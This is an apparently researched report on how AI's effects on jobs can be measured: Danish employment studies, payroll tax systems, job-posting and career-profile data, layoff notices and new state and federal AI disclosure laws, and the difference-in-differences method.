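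Those limits are tight, but less so than they may sound. Young workers held about 8% of the jobs, so a drop of a third of a percentage point is roughly 4% of young people's jobs at these workplaces. If all the encouraging employers had cut that much, young workers' national share of jobs would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, compared with an actual fall of about 0.6 points. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adoption can explain at most a small fraction of the decline, but the upper limit from their own figures is nearly a quarter.

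The design also cannot detect a change that affects AI users and non-users equally. If employers everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them, both groups of workplaces would shrink equally and the estimate would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the decline, along with the wider economy. They consider large spillovers unlikely, partly because 99.5% of people who had never used a chatbot reported no effect on their earnings. But this is poor evidence about hiring, because the survey left out people whom employers didn't hire.

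Employers seem to have used the time saved for other work. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent it on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI. Occupation was the only outcome in the register that changed. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their newest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job compared with non-users, which shows that the data could reveal an effect of that size.

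An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, followed workers to June 2024 and ruled out effects larger than 1%. The newer version adds six months of outcomes but no third survey, so its results apply to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about the autonomous agents that companies use now.

### A newer Danish study with a different answer

In September 2026, economists at Denmark's central bank published *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), with results that run to late 2025. The paper uses an official survey in which firms, rather than workers, report whether they use AI. It compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023, when only 15% did, with firms in the same industry that reported no use.

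Adopters were larger from the start and had more staff in exposed occupations, so Bonin and colleagues projected each firm's growth trend from 2021 and 2022 forward and measured how far the firm later departed from it. After two years, adopters had fallen about 6% further below their trends than non-adopters. By late 2025 the gap was 11%.

Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff accounted for the whole decline, and their employment ended up about 15% below trend. They reduced hiring rather than laying off more people. Across adopting firms, employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others, and the fall was sharper among young graduates. Large adopters kept their headcount on trend but shifted it away from exposed occupations. Wages did not respond.

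These results are consistent with small firms using AI instead of hiring, but the method depends heavily on two unusual years. Suppose adopters grew by 5% a year in 2021 and 2022, non-adopters grew by 2%, and everyone grew by 2% a year from 2023. By the end of 2025, adopters would be 8% below their old trend and non-adopters would be exactly on theirs. The gap would have widened steadily, as the real one did, even if AI had no effect. Such a slowdown would less easily explain why the gap is concentrated in exposed occupations, unless those occupations had also grown fastest before 2023. Bonin and colleagues do not claim a causal effect, since a firm's decisions about AI and staffing may both follow from a wider strategy.

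The two Danish studies disagree even about the same period. By the start of 2025, the central bank's gap was 6%, well outside the 2% limit that Humlum and Vestergaard put on changes in total hours. Different comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement. Humlum and Vestergaard were comparing more AI use with less, because 41% of workers at workplaces with no chatbot initiative had used a chatbot for work. The central bank compared early adopters with firms that reported no AI use. The concentration in small firms could also matter if larger workplaces carried more weight in Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates. Neither difference obviously accounts for the whole disagreement, and whether AI adoption has reduced hiring in Denmark remains open.

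The studies agree on national employment, which also matters to a government. The adopters that shrank employ too few people to affect total Danish employment. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, suggested that people who would otherwise have joined these firms had found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). Employment has also fallen in AI-exposed industries, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to adoption. Most of it arises because those industries contain more firms that are shrinking whether or not they use AI. An American researcher who can score only industries could not separate these two causes.

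The study also shows how much monthly records help. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the confidence interval ran from about −8% to +5%, too wide to distinguish a serious loss of jobs from modest growth.

### Faster payroll tax systems

Several countries collect payroll information for tax purposes much faster than the United States does. British employers report each employee's pay to the tax authority on or before payday, through PAYE Real Time Information. The Office for National Statistics publishes a first estimate of the number of employees about two weeks after the month ends, with breakdowns by age, region and industry. The reports do not include occupation, so a researcher would face the same problem as Tucker, although the data would arrive sooner.

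Early figures from such a system can also be wrong. The first estimate for May 2025 showed a fall of 109,000 employees, which the statistics office revised to 25,000 a month later. Employers' National Insurance contributions had gone up that April, so even an accurate figure would have had an obvious explanation other than AI.

Australia's Single Touch Payroll is similar. Employers report to the tax office each payday, and the reports have no occupation field. When a job ends, the employer also gives a reason, and redundancy is a separate category from resignation and dismissal. That category comes closer to identifying displacement than anything in an American wage record, although it does not show why the job became redundant.

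Norway's system is more useful than Sweden's for detecting job displacement early. Norwegian employers report each worker's occupation and hours by the fifth of the following month. Swedish employers also report every worker's pay monthly, but Statistics Sweden keeps occupations in a separate, slower register, so researchers have to combine the two.

Faster results alone would not have settled the Danish disagreement, because both studies relied on surveys to find out who used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's latest results appeared in March 2026, 15 months after their data ended, even though the register is updated continuously.

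| Source | How often employers report | When data become usable | Who is covered | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wage records, through LEHD | Quarterly | 4–6 months after the quarter | About 96% of wage and salary workers | Some states only |
| US federal tax filings | Yearly | 1–2 years | Employees and independent contractors | Not on employers' pay forms |
| Denmark's employee register | Monthly | Updated continuously | All employee jobs | Yes |
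| Britain's PAYE Real Time Information | Every payday | About two weeks after the month for a first estimate | Employees on PAYE payrolls | No |
| Australia's Single Touch Payroll | Every payday | Within weeks | Nearly all employees | No, but gives the reason a job ended |
| Norway's employer reports | Monthly | Reports due on the 5th of the next month | Employees | Yes |
| Sweden's employer declarations | Monthly | Declarations due the next month | Employees | In a separate register |

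## What job postings and online career profiles can show

Even the fastest payroll tax system records a hire only after someone has started work. Job postings appear weeks earlier. Studies in the United States and Britain have found that postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, but it is less clear that AI was the cause, because the American decline began before ChatGPT was released. Postings also measure advertising rather than hiring, and AI has made advertisements easier to write.

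### From web page to dataset

Lightcast, Indeed and Revelio Labs are among the main suppliers of postings data. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes software that has collected advertisements from more than 220,000 job boards and company websites. Postings on sites the software visits daily enter the data within 36 hours.

Employers often advertise the same job in several places, and Lightcast discards as duplicates up to 80% of the advertisements it collects. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) and the notes of Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, show that the companies remove duplicates in different ways.

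| | Indeed | Lightcast | Revelio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where postings come from | Indeed's own site and the wider internet | Job boards and company websites | Company websites, job boards and staffing firms |
| What counts as a duplicate | The same job on several sites | Same title, company and location within 60 days | Same employer, role and city, overlapping dates and closely matching text |
| How it assigns occupations | Its own categories, from standardised job titles | Written rules, then machine learning where no rule fits | Machine learning that compares the text with O*NET occupations |

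Under these rules, if an insurer advertised one clerk's job on different sites every day for a year, Lightcast would count six postings. Lightcast also reclassifies all its postings, old and new, every four weeks with its latest software. This keeps them comparable, but a decline an analyst saw in March may look different in June.

Revelio also collects more than 100 million American career profiles from sites such as LinkedIn, covering about two thirds of the workforce. Each profile lists a person's employers, job titles and employment dates, so together they work like matched employer-employee data with occupations included.

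### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

The ADP study could not identify which firms used AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used job postings to identify them. For the paper's May 2026 version, they searched 199 million postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", which appeared in about 603,000. A language model then picked out 132,000 in which the employer wanted someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had placed at least one such posting by March 2025. By this definition, 10,433 of 281,111 firms were adopters. Adopters averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms.

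This method misses firms whose staff use chatbots but that haven't recruited a specialist, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. But the classification seems to pick up real use. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of job descriptions on workers' profiles that mentioned generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at firms classified as adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

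Hosseini and Lichtinger then used Revelio's profiles to count junior and senior staff at each firm. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and non-adopters. It then fell at adopters, by about 9% relative to non-adopters within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing on its earlier trend. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers. Separations of junior workers also fell, by about a quarter as much as hires.

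The paper describes the fall in junior hiring as about 80%, which greatly overstates the change at a typical adopter. Adopters made 4.0 fewer junior hires per quarter than they otherwise would have, and the paper divides this by an average of 5.06 to get 80%. That average appears to cover all firms, most of which are small. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is a cut of a little over 25%. This smaller figure also fits the employment result better. An 80% cut would have meant about 12 fewer junior hires a quarter at firms with some 225 junior staff, which would have reduced that staff by far more than the reported 9% by March 2025.

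The decline in junior employment began in the first quarter of 2023, when only about 500 of the eventual 10,433 adopters had advertised for anyone to install AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring early because they expected AI to do junior work later. However, when the researchers aligned firms by the date of their first such advertisement, junior employment showed no significant decline in the two years before it. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was down 8% after eight quarters. The two results are difficult to reconcile, because if firms had cut back in anticipation, those that first advertised in 2024 should have been losing junior staff before they advertised.

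At adopters, junior jobs in high-exposure occupations (the top quarter by β) fell by about 7% relative to those in low-exposure occupations. But they had been growing faster before ChatGPT, and the fall reversed only about half of that relative gain. This could be a correction after a hiring boom, although senior jobs in the same occupations had also grown quickly and did not fall back.

Postings also describe the work itself, which payroll files do not. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,000 postings from 1,000 firms to O*NET tasks. At firms that adopted AI, tasks with high AI exposure became less common in junior postings after ChatGPT's release, but not in senior ones. The junior result was only marginally significant. If it holds up, it would be more direct evidence of AI taking over junior work than a fall in headcount, which has many possible causes.

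### Larger effects in Britain

Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London studied British job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He did not observe AI adoption, so he scored each firm by the average AI exposure of its workers' occupations. King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release, employment at highly exposed firms fell by 4.5% on average and junior employment by 5.8%. Postings for highly exposed occupations fell by 23.4%, and their advertised pay fell by 6.3%.

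Postings can fall much more than employment because they reflect hiring rather than headcount. Suppose a firm of 100 people replaces 20 leavers a year. If it cuts hiring by 23%, it ends the year with about five fewer people, or 5% of its workforce. Postings are therefore a more sensitive measure than headcount, but a large percentage fall in postings can easily make job losses look larger than they are.

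Other estimates of the decline in postings are smaller than 23.4%. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) puts British postings in the second quarter of 2025 at 5.5% below the level expected from earlier hiring patterns. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey later examined 39 countries and found an average decline of 6.1% in occupations with many exposed tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). These studies compare different groups, so their figures need not agree.

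Klein Teeselink told Singh (2026), in the interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that the British results might reflect uncertainty. Firms that do not know whether they will need people in a few years may put off hiring before AI has taken over any work. AI would still have reduced hiring, but the effect could reverse if the technology fell short of their expectations.

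### The New York Fed's analysis

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a different conclusion using American job postings. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, published in May 2026 on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, compared Lightcast postings for occupations with more and less AI exposure. Occupations counted as high-exposure if they scored at least 0.2 on Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of observed exposure. For each quarter from 2018 to 2025, the economists estimated how much the gap in postings between the two groups differed from its level just before ChatGPT's release.

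Postings for exposed occupations fell relative to those for other occupations, but the fall began before 2022 and did not clearly speed up after ChatGPT's release. Remote work is one possible reason for this pre-trend. The gap stopped growing after 2023, even though AI models were improving and more people were using them. The economists conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not the main cause.

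They also compared junior and senior postings within exposed occupations and found no clear divergence. This result is less persuasive because, according to Lightcast's *Job seniority*, the company labels a posting "junior" or "senior" only if the wording indicates it. It puts all other postings in an "intermediate" category, which in practice means unspecified. If an insurer advertised trainee jobs under the plain title "claims clerk" and then stopped, the junior count would not change.

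Hosseini and Lichtinger's results are consistent with the absence of a national break in postings. Adopters account for only 16% of employment in their data, and a smaller share of junior jobs. A 9% fall in junior employment at those firms would lower total junior employment by about 1%, and less if other firms hired some of the people they turned away. Other changes in national postings could easily hide an effect that small. If the decline is confined to large adopters, it may not call for a national response yet.

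### Postings in 2026

Indeed Hiring Lab's index of American job postings stood at 102.4 on 30 April 2026, 2.4% above its pre-pandemic level. The index had peaked at about 160 in early 2022, and the April reading was among the lowest since spring 2021, though slightly above a trough in October 2025. The official survey, which counts openings rather than advertisements, found 7.7 million in October 2026, little changed from the month before. Salaries in new postings also changed little that month, slipping about 0.1% from September, according to Revelio Labs.

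The mix of postings is more informative than these national totals. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that postings were shifting towards senior roles. Its software classifies every posting as entry, mid or senior level by its tasks, such as managing other people, so the text doesn't need to include the word "junior". This method may partly explain why Indeed found a shift and the New York Fed did not, although the Fed looked only at exposed occupations. A shift across all occupations could also come from a general hiring slowdown.

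### When postings and hires come apart

Employers sometimes advertise when they have no particular job to fill. Some keep "evergreen" postings open to collect applications all year, and others want to see who is available. The official survey avoids some of this by counting only jobs that employers are actively trying to fill within 30 days. Revelio counts any posting that was online at any point in the month, which is one reason its totals are higher. Both series still fell by about 30% between January 2022 and mid-2025, so advertisements without real jobs did not hide the national slowdown.

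Conversely, one advertisement can lead to several hires. If an insurer that usually hires 20 clerks a year through a single standing advertisement hires only five, its hiring falls by 75% but the number of postings does not change. Lightcast records the number of openings when an advertisement states it, but many advertisements do not.

Some job openings are never advertised online. A restaurant may put a sign in the window, and an accountancy firm may recruit trainees through university visits or promote someone from within. Their absence does not distort a trend in postings if their share of all openings stays constant. But if firms responded to large numbers of AI-written applications by relying more on personal recommendations, postings would fall even if no jobs were lost.

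Coverage of the websites also changes. Lightcast has warned customers to expect changes in its British and Canadian counts, according to the list of articles in its *Postings*. If postings for office clerks fell by 8%, a government would need to rule out a change in how the data were compiled before looking for an economic cause. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD comparison of Lightcast data with official vacancies in four countries, found that postings represent regions considerably better than occupations or industries. This is a drawback for detecting AI's effects, which researchers usually look for by occupation.

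Career profiles avoid some of these problems because they record jobs that people say they have held. But people can be slow to update them, especially after a layoff. A clerk laid off in May might still appear to have the job in September. Revelio estimates the missing changes from how late people's updates have been in the past. If workers displaced by AI took longer than others to update their profiles, its estimates would undercount them when a government most needed to know. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the profiles they studied in May 2025 and again in April 2026 to catch late updates. This makes their figures more reliable, but waiting that long is no use for early warning.

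Professionals are also much more likely than manual workers to have a profile. Revelio corrects for this with weights, so that if only a quarter of Vermont's nurses had profiles, each nurse with a profile would count as four. The correction gives the right number of nurses, but it assumes that those without profiles change jobs the same way as those with them. Revelio's own employment series leaves out freelancers and the self-employed and, like benefit claims, misses graduates who have not yet found a first job.

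### How AI can raise postings without raising hiring

Writing a job post takes effort, which discourages employers who are not serious about hiring. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, tested what happens when AI removes most of that effort, using an experiment on an online marketplace for remote work such as programming and copy editing. For six weeks in mid-2023, the site randomly offered some new employers a first draft of their job post written by a language model. The employer described the job in a sentence or two and could edit the draft.

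Of the employers who were offered an AI tool for writing job posts, about three quarters used it. The offer made employers 19% more likely to post a job and cut writing time by 44%, but the number of hires did not increase. Posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, which almost exactly offsets the increase in posting (1.19 × 0.85 = 1.01).

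Some of the extra posts came from employers with little intention of hiring. The draft posts were also more generic, asking for an experienced go-getter, for example, where a person might have asked for four years of Python. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier draft of the paper, concluded that this vagueness reduced hiring even among employers who would have posted a job anyway. Those employers put less thought into describing what they needed, so they had more trouble finding a suitable person.

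The same problem can hide an actual fall in hiring. The relationship is:

hires = postings × hires per posting

Suppose employers place 1,000 advertisements for bookkeepers and make one hire for every two, or 500 hires. A year later, with AI writing the advertisements, postings are up 10% to 1,100, but hires per posting have fallen 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4. Employers now make 440 hires, which is 12% fewer:

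1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88

An analyst who had only the postings would report that demand for bookkeepers was growing.

The effect is probably smaller in the wider economy than on this marketplace. Only a quarter of newcomers who started writing a post there published it, compared with 92% of experienced employers, so AI could add few posts from experienced employers. An insurance company with a recruitment department would presumably publish its advertisements anyway. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations would remove the distortion if AI raised postings equally in both. But employers of office workers, whose jobs are more exposed, may well also use AI more in recruitment. If so, postings would be most inflated in the occupations where researchers expect hiring to fall, and the comparison would understate the decline.

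When advertising gets cheaper, a flat or rising count of job postings is weak evidence that hiring has held up. A lasting fall in an occupation's postings is harder to dismiss, provided the data company has not changed its sources or methods. Either way, postings need to be checked against payroll records, which can show, a month or two after the advertisements appear, whether employers took people on.

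## What layoff notices and employers' stated reasons can show

Employers have to file a layoff notice before the jobs end, and a state can use the form to ask why they are cutting the jobs. New York has asked about automation since March 2025. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none named AI or any other technology. In public announcements, American employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Both figures depend on what employers chose to disclose, and employers have reasons to hide AI's role from regulators but mention it to investors.

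### What a notice contains and which layoffs need none

The federal WARN notice that an employer sends to the state must list the job titles affected and the number of workers in each, so an analyst could match the titles to a task-exposure index without asking the employer about AI. But the lists that states publish often give only the company, place, date and total number of workers.

In *List of companies laying off employees in December*, Blake (2026) used notices found by the private site WARNTracker.com to count more than 4,000 workers whose jobs were due to end that month. By 30 November the list showed that Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream would lay off 1,095 people in Bakersfield and 448 in Tulare on 19 December. Payroll files could not yet show those losses, because the workers were still being paid.

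The 4,000 are about 0.2% of the 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month. Blake's list may be incomplete, but even one ten times as long would cover only about 2%. One reason the share is so small is that the federal thresholds apply to each site separately. If an insurer dismissed 30 clerks at each of ten branches, 300 people would lose their jobs without a federal notice, even if all ten branches closed. Attrition and reduced hiring never require a notice.

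State laws cover some layoffs that the federal Act misses. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), California requires notice when a workplace that has employed at least 75 people lays off 50 or more within 30 days, regardless of their share of the staff. The firm of 1,000 that could dismiss 180 people from one site without federal notice would therefore have to give notice in California. It would not have to in New York, where a layoff without a closure requires notice only if it affects at least 250 people or a third of the site's staff. But New York's law covers smaller employers than the federal Act does, starting at 50 full-time staff, and requires 90 days' notice instead of 60.

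### New York's checkbox

On New York's WARN form, employers report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those that tick the box must name the technology. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), companies instead gave reasons such as economic circumstances, bankruptcy, relocation, the sale of the business or the end of a contract.

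If automation had contributed to the layoffs at 5% of the 160 companies and all of them had reported it, about eight would have ticked the box. The chance of none doing so would be less than one in a thousand. At 2% of companies, that chance would still be only about 4%. So either automation plays a part in very few of New York's mass layoffs, or companies are not reporting it.

Employers have little reason to report automation on New York's form. The state added the question without amending its WARN law, so employers may think that answering is optional. It has not defined "technological innovation or automation", and employers may be unsure whether to report it when it is only a contributing factor rather than the sole cause. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb as saying that "a checkbox is only going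 to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

An employer's truthful answer can also fail to show that AI led to a layoff. Suppose a bank cancels its contract with a call centre because a language model now answers the calls. The call centre lays off 200 people and truthfully reports that it lost a contract. The bank files no notice because it has dismissed nobody.

A New York State Senate bill, the *artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (2026), would write the question into law by requiring employers to state whether AI or automation caused the job losses "in whole or in part" and to estimate the percentage of positions affected. The bill would also set up a two-year pilot to evaluate compliance and the accuracy of the data, which would be the first real check on whether employers answer truthfully.

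### How Connecticut and California ask

Connecticut has required a similar disclosure since 1 October 2026. Employers that send the state a federal WARN notice must disclose whether the reductions "are related to" their use of AI or another technological change, as Ogletree Deakins explains. The National Law Review reports that this duty applies to every such notice. Two months of notices are too few to judge how well the requirement works.

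California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires far more detail. If AI or other automation caused a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must identify it as a technology displacement in the notice's heading. The notice must also give the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of system. The state will publish a quarterly summary. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, although the law does not set one and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January.

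These details would make California's notices the best official record of AI displacement in the country, if employers file them. But California doesn't ask employers who omit the heading whether AI played a part, so a notice without it could mean that AI played no part or that the employer preferred not to mention it.

Lawmakers changed the bill considerably before passing it. The June version, which Thomson Reuters (2026) describes, covered only layoffs that automation had caused "in whole", so almost any employer could have avoided it by citing a second cause. Other drafts would have made employers notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Those notices would have been the first official record of reduced hiring in the United States. The final law instead requires a single report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028, which may recommend such a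 notice. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law left the existing thresholds and penalties unchanged.

### What employers announce in public

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find work, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

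| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts that employers attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The November jump probably comes largely from Procter & Gamble, an Ohio company that said that month it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 job cuts in November, and announced cuts in Ohio reached 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the most on record for that industry, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts.

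A plan to cut jobs through 2030 is weak evidence of job losses in November. If a company announced 12,000 cuts and spread them evenly over four years, the count of announced cuts would rise by 12,000 at once, while the company would shrink by 250 people a month. It might do much of this through attrition, with few layoffs. Such an announcement is still valuable for planning because it gives workers and local governments years of warning instead of 60 days.

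Only part of the rise in AI's share over the year reflects an unusual 2025, when government bodies announced roughly 300,000 cuts. Without those, AI's share that year would have been about 6%, still far below the later figure of 21%. The number of cuts that employers attributed to AI also rose by 160%, while cuts for all other reasons fell by half. The count doesn't show whether AI is causing more job losses or employers are citing it for reorganisations that they would have called restructuring two years ago.

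The 142,393 cuts that employers blamed on AI come to about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges. Even if every one of these cuts were real and immediate, weekly benefit claims would hardly change. This helps to explain how announced cuts could jump in November while new claims stayed very low, a contrast that Marketplace's *What to make of recent unemployment data* (2026) describes.

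### Why the two records disagree

Investors may welcome an announcement that AI is replacing staff. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026), written for shareholders, describes AI as "a margin lever" for older companies, meaning a way to raise profits by cutting costs. This gives companies an incentive to blame layoffs on AI, which suggests that they can do the same work with fewer people, rather than admit that sales are falling. The article doesn't show that Procter & Gamble or Allstate acted on this incentive.

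Naming AI on a government form brings the company no such benefit and may attract attention from unions, journalists and legislators. Most reorganisations have several causes, so an employer could mention AI to shareholders and leave it off the notice without lying outright in either place. Even public attributions can be vague. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, told Marketplace that Procter & Gamble and Allstate had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" their cuts to AI.

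Employers would have a stronger incentive not to report automation as the reason for layoffs if reporting it cost them money. Another New York proposal, the "automation displacement protection act", would give workers who lose their jobs to automation 90 days of continued employment or equivalent wages, or a place in a retraining programme. For 100 clerks who earn $1,000 a week, the wages alone would come to about $1.3 million. Unless someone investigated, the employer could avoid paying by describing the layoffs as a reorganisation. The protection might be worth having, but the state should not then expect layoff notices to provide reliable statistics on automation.

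The true figure does not necessarily lie between New York's zero and Challenger's 142,393. Challenger's figure may include cuts that AI did not cause, but it omits cuts by employers that never mention AI. Neither record is designed to capture reduced hiring, where the payroll and wage records show the clearest change.

### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

The federal bill S. 3108 would replace this mixture of forms and press releases with regular reports. Employers would have to report their AI-related layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have to publish the results within 60 days of the same date. Layoffs between January and March would therefore appear by 30 May, two to five months after they happened, which is somewhat faster than the Census Bureau's linked wage records.

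The Labor Department would have 180 days after enactment to issue rules on which private companies must report, taking into account their workforce, value and effect on employment. It could collect the answers through an existing survey instead of a new form.

The bill counts a layoff only if it is "substantially due to" AI replacing or automating the person's work. Other measures use different tests:

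| Measure | Who must answer | Test of AI's role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN form | Employers filing a state notice | "Contributed" | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut's disclosure | Employers filing a federal notice | "Related to" | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Employers whose layoffs meet the test | "In whole or in substantial part" | Signed in September 2026 |
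| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, yearly | "Because of" | Passed by the legislature; unsigned in late August 2026 |
| S. 3108 | Public companies, federal agencies and some private companies, quarterly | "Substantially due to" | Referred to a Senate committee in November 2025 |

Suppose an insurer lays off 100 claims clerks. It would have cut 70 of them anyway because sales fell, and AI allowed it to cut the other 30. In New York and Connecticut it should answer yes. Under S. 3108 it would have to give a number, and 30 seems the best answer. But managers could defend zero, on the grounds that sales were the main reason for the layoff, or 100, if they would not have dared to cut the department at all without AI. The bill does not define "substantially". The company would also need to know how many people it would have kept without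 AI, which few managers could say with confidence.

The bill's sponsors argue that "good policy starts with good data", in Senator Warner's words (*Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, Senator Mark Warner's office, 2025). The bill has advantages over layoff notices. It has no 50-person threshold, so a public company that laid off 30 clerks at each of ten branches would have to report them. It also covers attrition and hiring, and the hiring figures would discourage readers from treating the gross number of lost jobs as AI's total effect.

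New York's zero is the best evidence against expecting much from S. 3108, which relies on the same kind of self-reporting. Its text provides for no audits or penalties. It requires industry codes but not occupations, although the Labor Department could ask for more. It may also miss the firms where AI reduces employment. In the Danish central bank's study, the fall in employment after AI adoption came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 staff, which are rarely listed on a stock exchange. New York's AI Labor Information Act would reach more of these firms. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) says that the act would also collect the hours that employers cut or added because of AI, but only once a year.

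S. 3108 would be more useful for showing which industries report AI-related changes than for estimating how many jobs AI has eliminated. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Two earlier ways of establishing the cause

Until 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics ran the Mass Layoff Statistics programme, which identified layoffs without waiting for employers to report them. State agencies looked for establishments whose workers had filed at least 50 initial claims for unemployment insurance within five weeks. They then asked private employers whether the layoffs would last more than 30 days and what had caused them, with automation among the listed reasons. The Bureau ended the programme to meet federal budget cuts.

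Benefit claims triggered the interview, so an employer that failed to send a notice could still be counted. Employers also answered confidentially, so they had less reason to tailor their answers to impress investors or avoid public criticism. The programme still relied on the employer's account and missed small layoffs. If 58% of workers file, as in the six Californian layoffs, an employer would have to dismiss about 86 people to generate 50 claims. The interview also took place after the job loss, so the reasons it recorded could not be used to warn of a layoff.

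Trade Adjustment Assistance helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers, their union, their employer or a state official could petition the Labor Department, which then investigated the layoff. Officials examined the company's sales, production and imports, and could survey its customers to find out whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. Officials had to show that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoff, but not that imports were the main cause. If the petition succeeded, the workers could receive retraining and income support.

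An investigation like this could resolve the call-centre case, because officials would ask the bank why it had cancelled the contract. It would also give workers a reason to come forward, whereas New York's form relies on companies, which have no reason to tick the box. But officials would need different evidence: software contracts, records of AI use, and an account of who did each task before and after the layoffs. AI's contribution may be harder to isolate than that of imports, because AI can save many people a little time without completely replacing any of them.

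Investigating every layoff would be slow and expensive, and the number of successful petitions would depend partly on how many workers had heard of the programme. A government could instead investigate a random sample of large layoffs and compare the findings with the employers' reports, which would show how often employers conceal or exaggerate AI's role. The Labor Department's authority to investigate new trade petitions lapsed in July 2022, so it would need a new law to investigate AI's role in layoffs.

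## How AI is separated from other causes

Employers' accounts of why they cut jobs are unreliable, so economists usually infer AI's effect by comparing occupations. If jobs that AI can do decline relative to other jobs after AI arrives, AI may be the reason. But most AI-exposed jobs are office jobs, and the pandemic, the move to remote work, a hiring boom and the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades have also affected office work since 2020.

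### The comparison behind most studies

The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in employment in less exposed occupations from the change in exposed ones. Suppose exposed occupations employ 1,000 young workers when ChatGPT is released and 920 three years later, a fall of 8%. In less exposed occupations, the number rises from 1,000 to 1,040, a rise of 4%. The estimate is −8 − 4 = −12 percentage points.

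The method compares each group with its own past, so permanent differences between the groups, such as higher pay in exposed jobs, do not affect the estimate. A 3% fall in employment everywhere during a recession would not affect it either, because the recession would lower the change in both groups equally.

A regression extends the method to many occupations with different degrees of exposure. For a single technology, the equation that Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, use is:

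y_it = β (Z_i × Post_t) + α_i + δ_t + ε_it

- y_it is the outcome for occupation i at time t, such as the junior share of new hires.
- Z_i is the occupation's exposure score, which stays fixed over time.
- Post_t is 1 after the technology arrives and 0 before.
- α_i is the occupation's permanent level.
- δ_t is whatever affects all occupations equally at time t.
- ε_it is the variation that the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.
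- β is the estimate: how much more the outcome changed for each extra unit of exposure.

β measures AI's effect only if exposed and less exposed occupations would have changed by the same amount without AI. This is the parallel-trends assumption. In the example, it means that exposed jobs would also have grown by 4%, to 1,040, so AI has cost 120 jobs.

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. They usually run an event study, which estimates the gap separately for each month or year. Suppose exposed occupations had already grown by 5 points less than the others in the three years before ChatGPT. If that trend had continued, it would account for 5 of the 12 points and leave 7 to attribute to AI. That it continued is also an assumption, since whatever caused the earlier gap may have faded or grown stronger.

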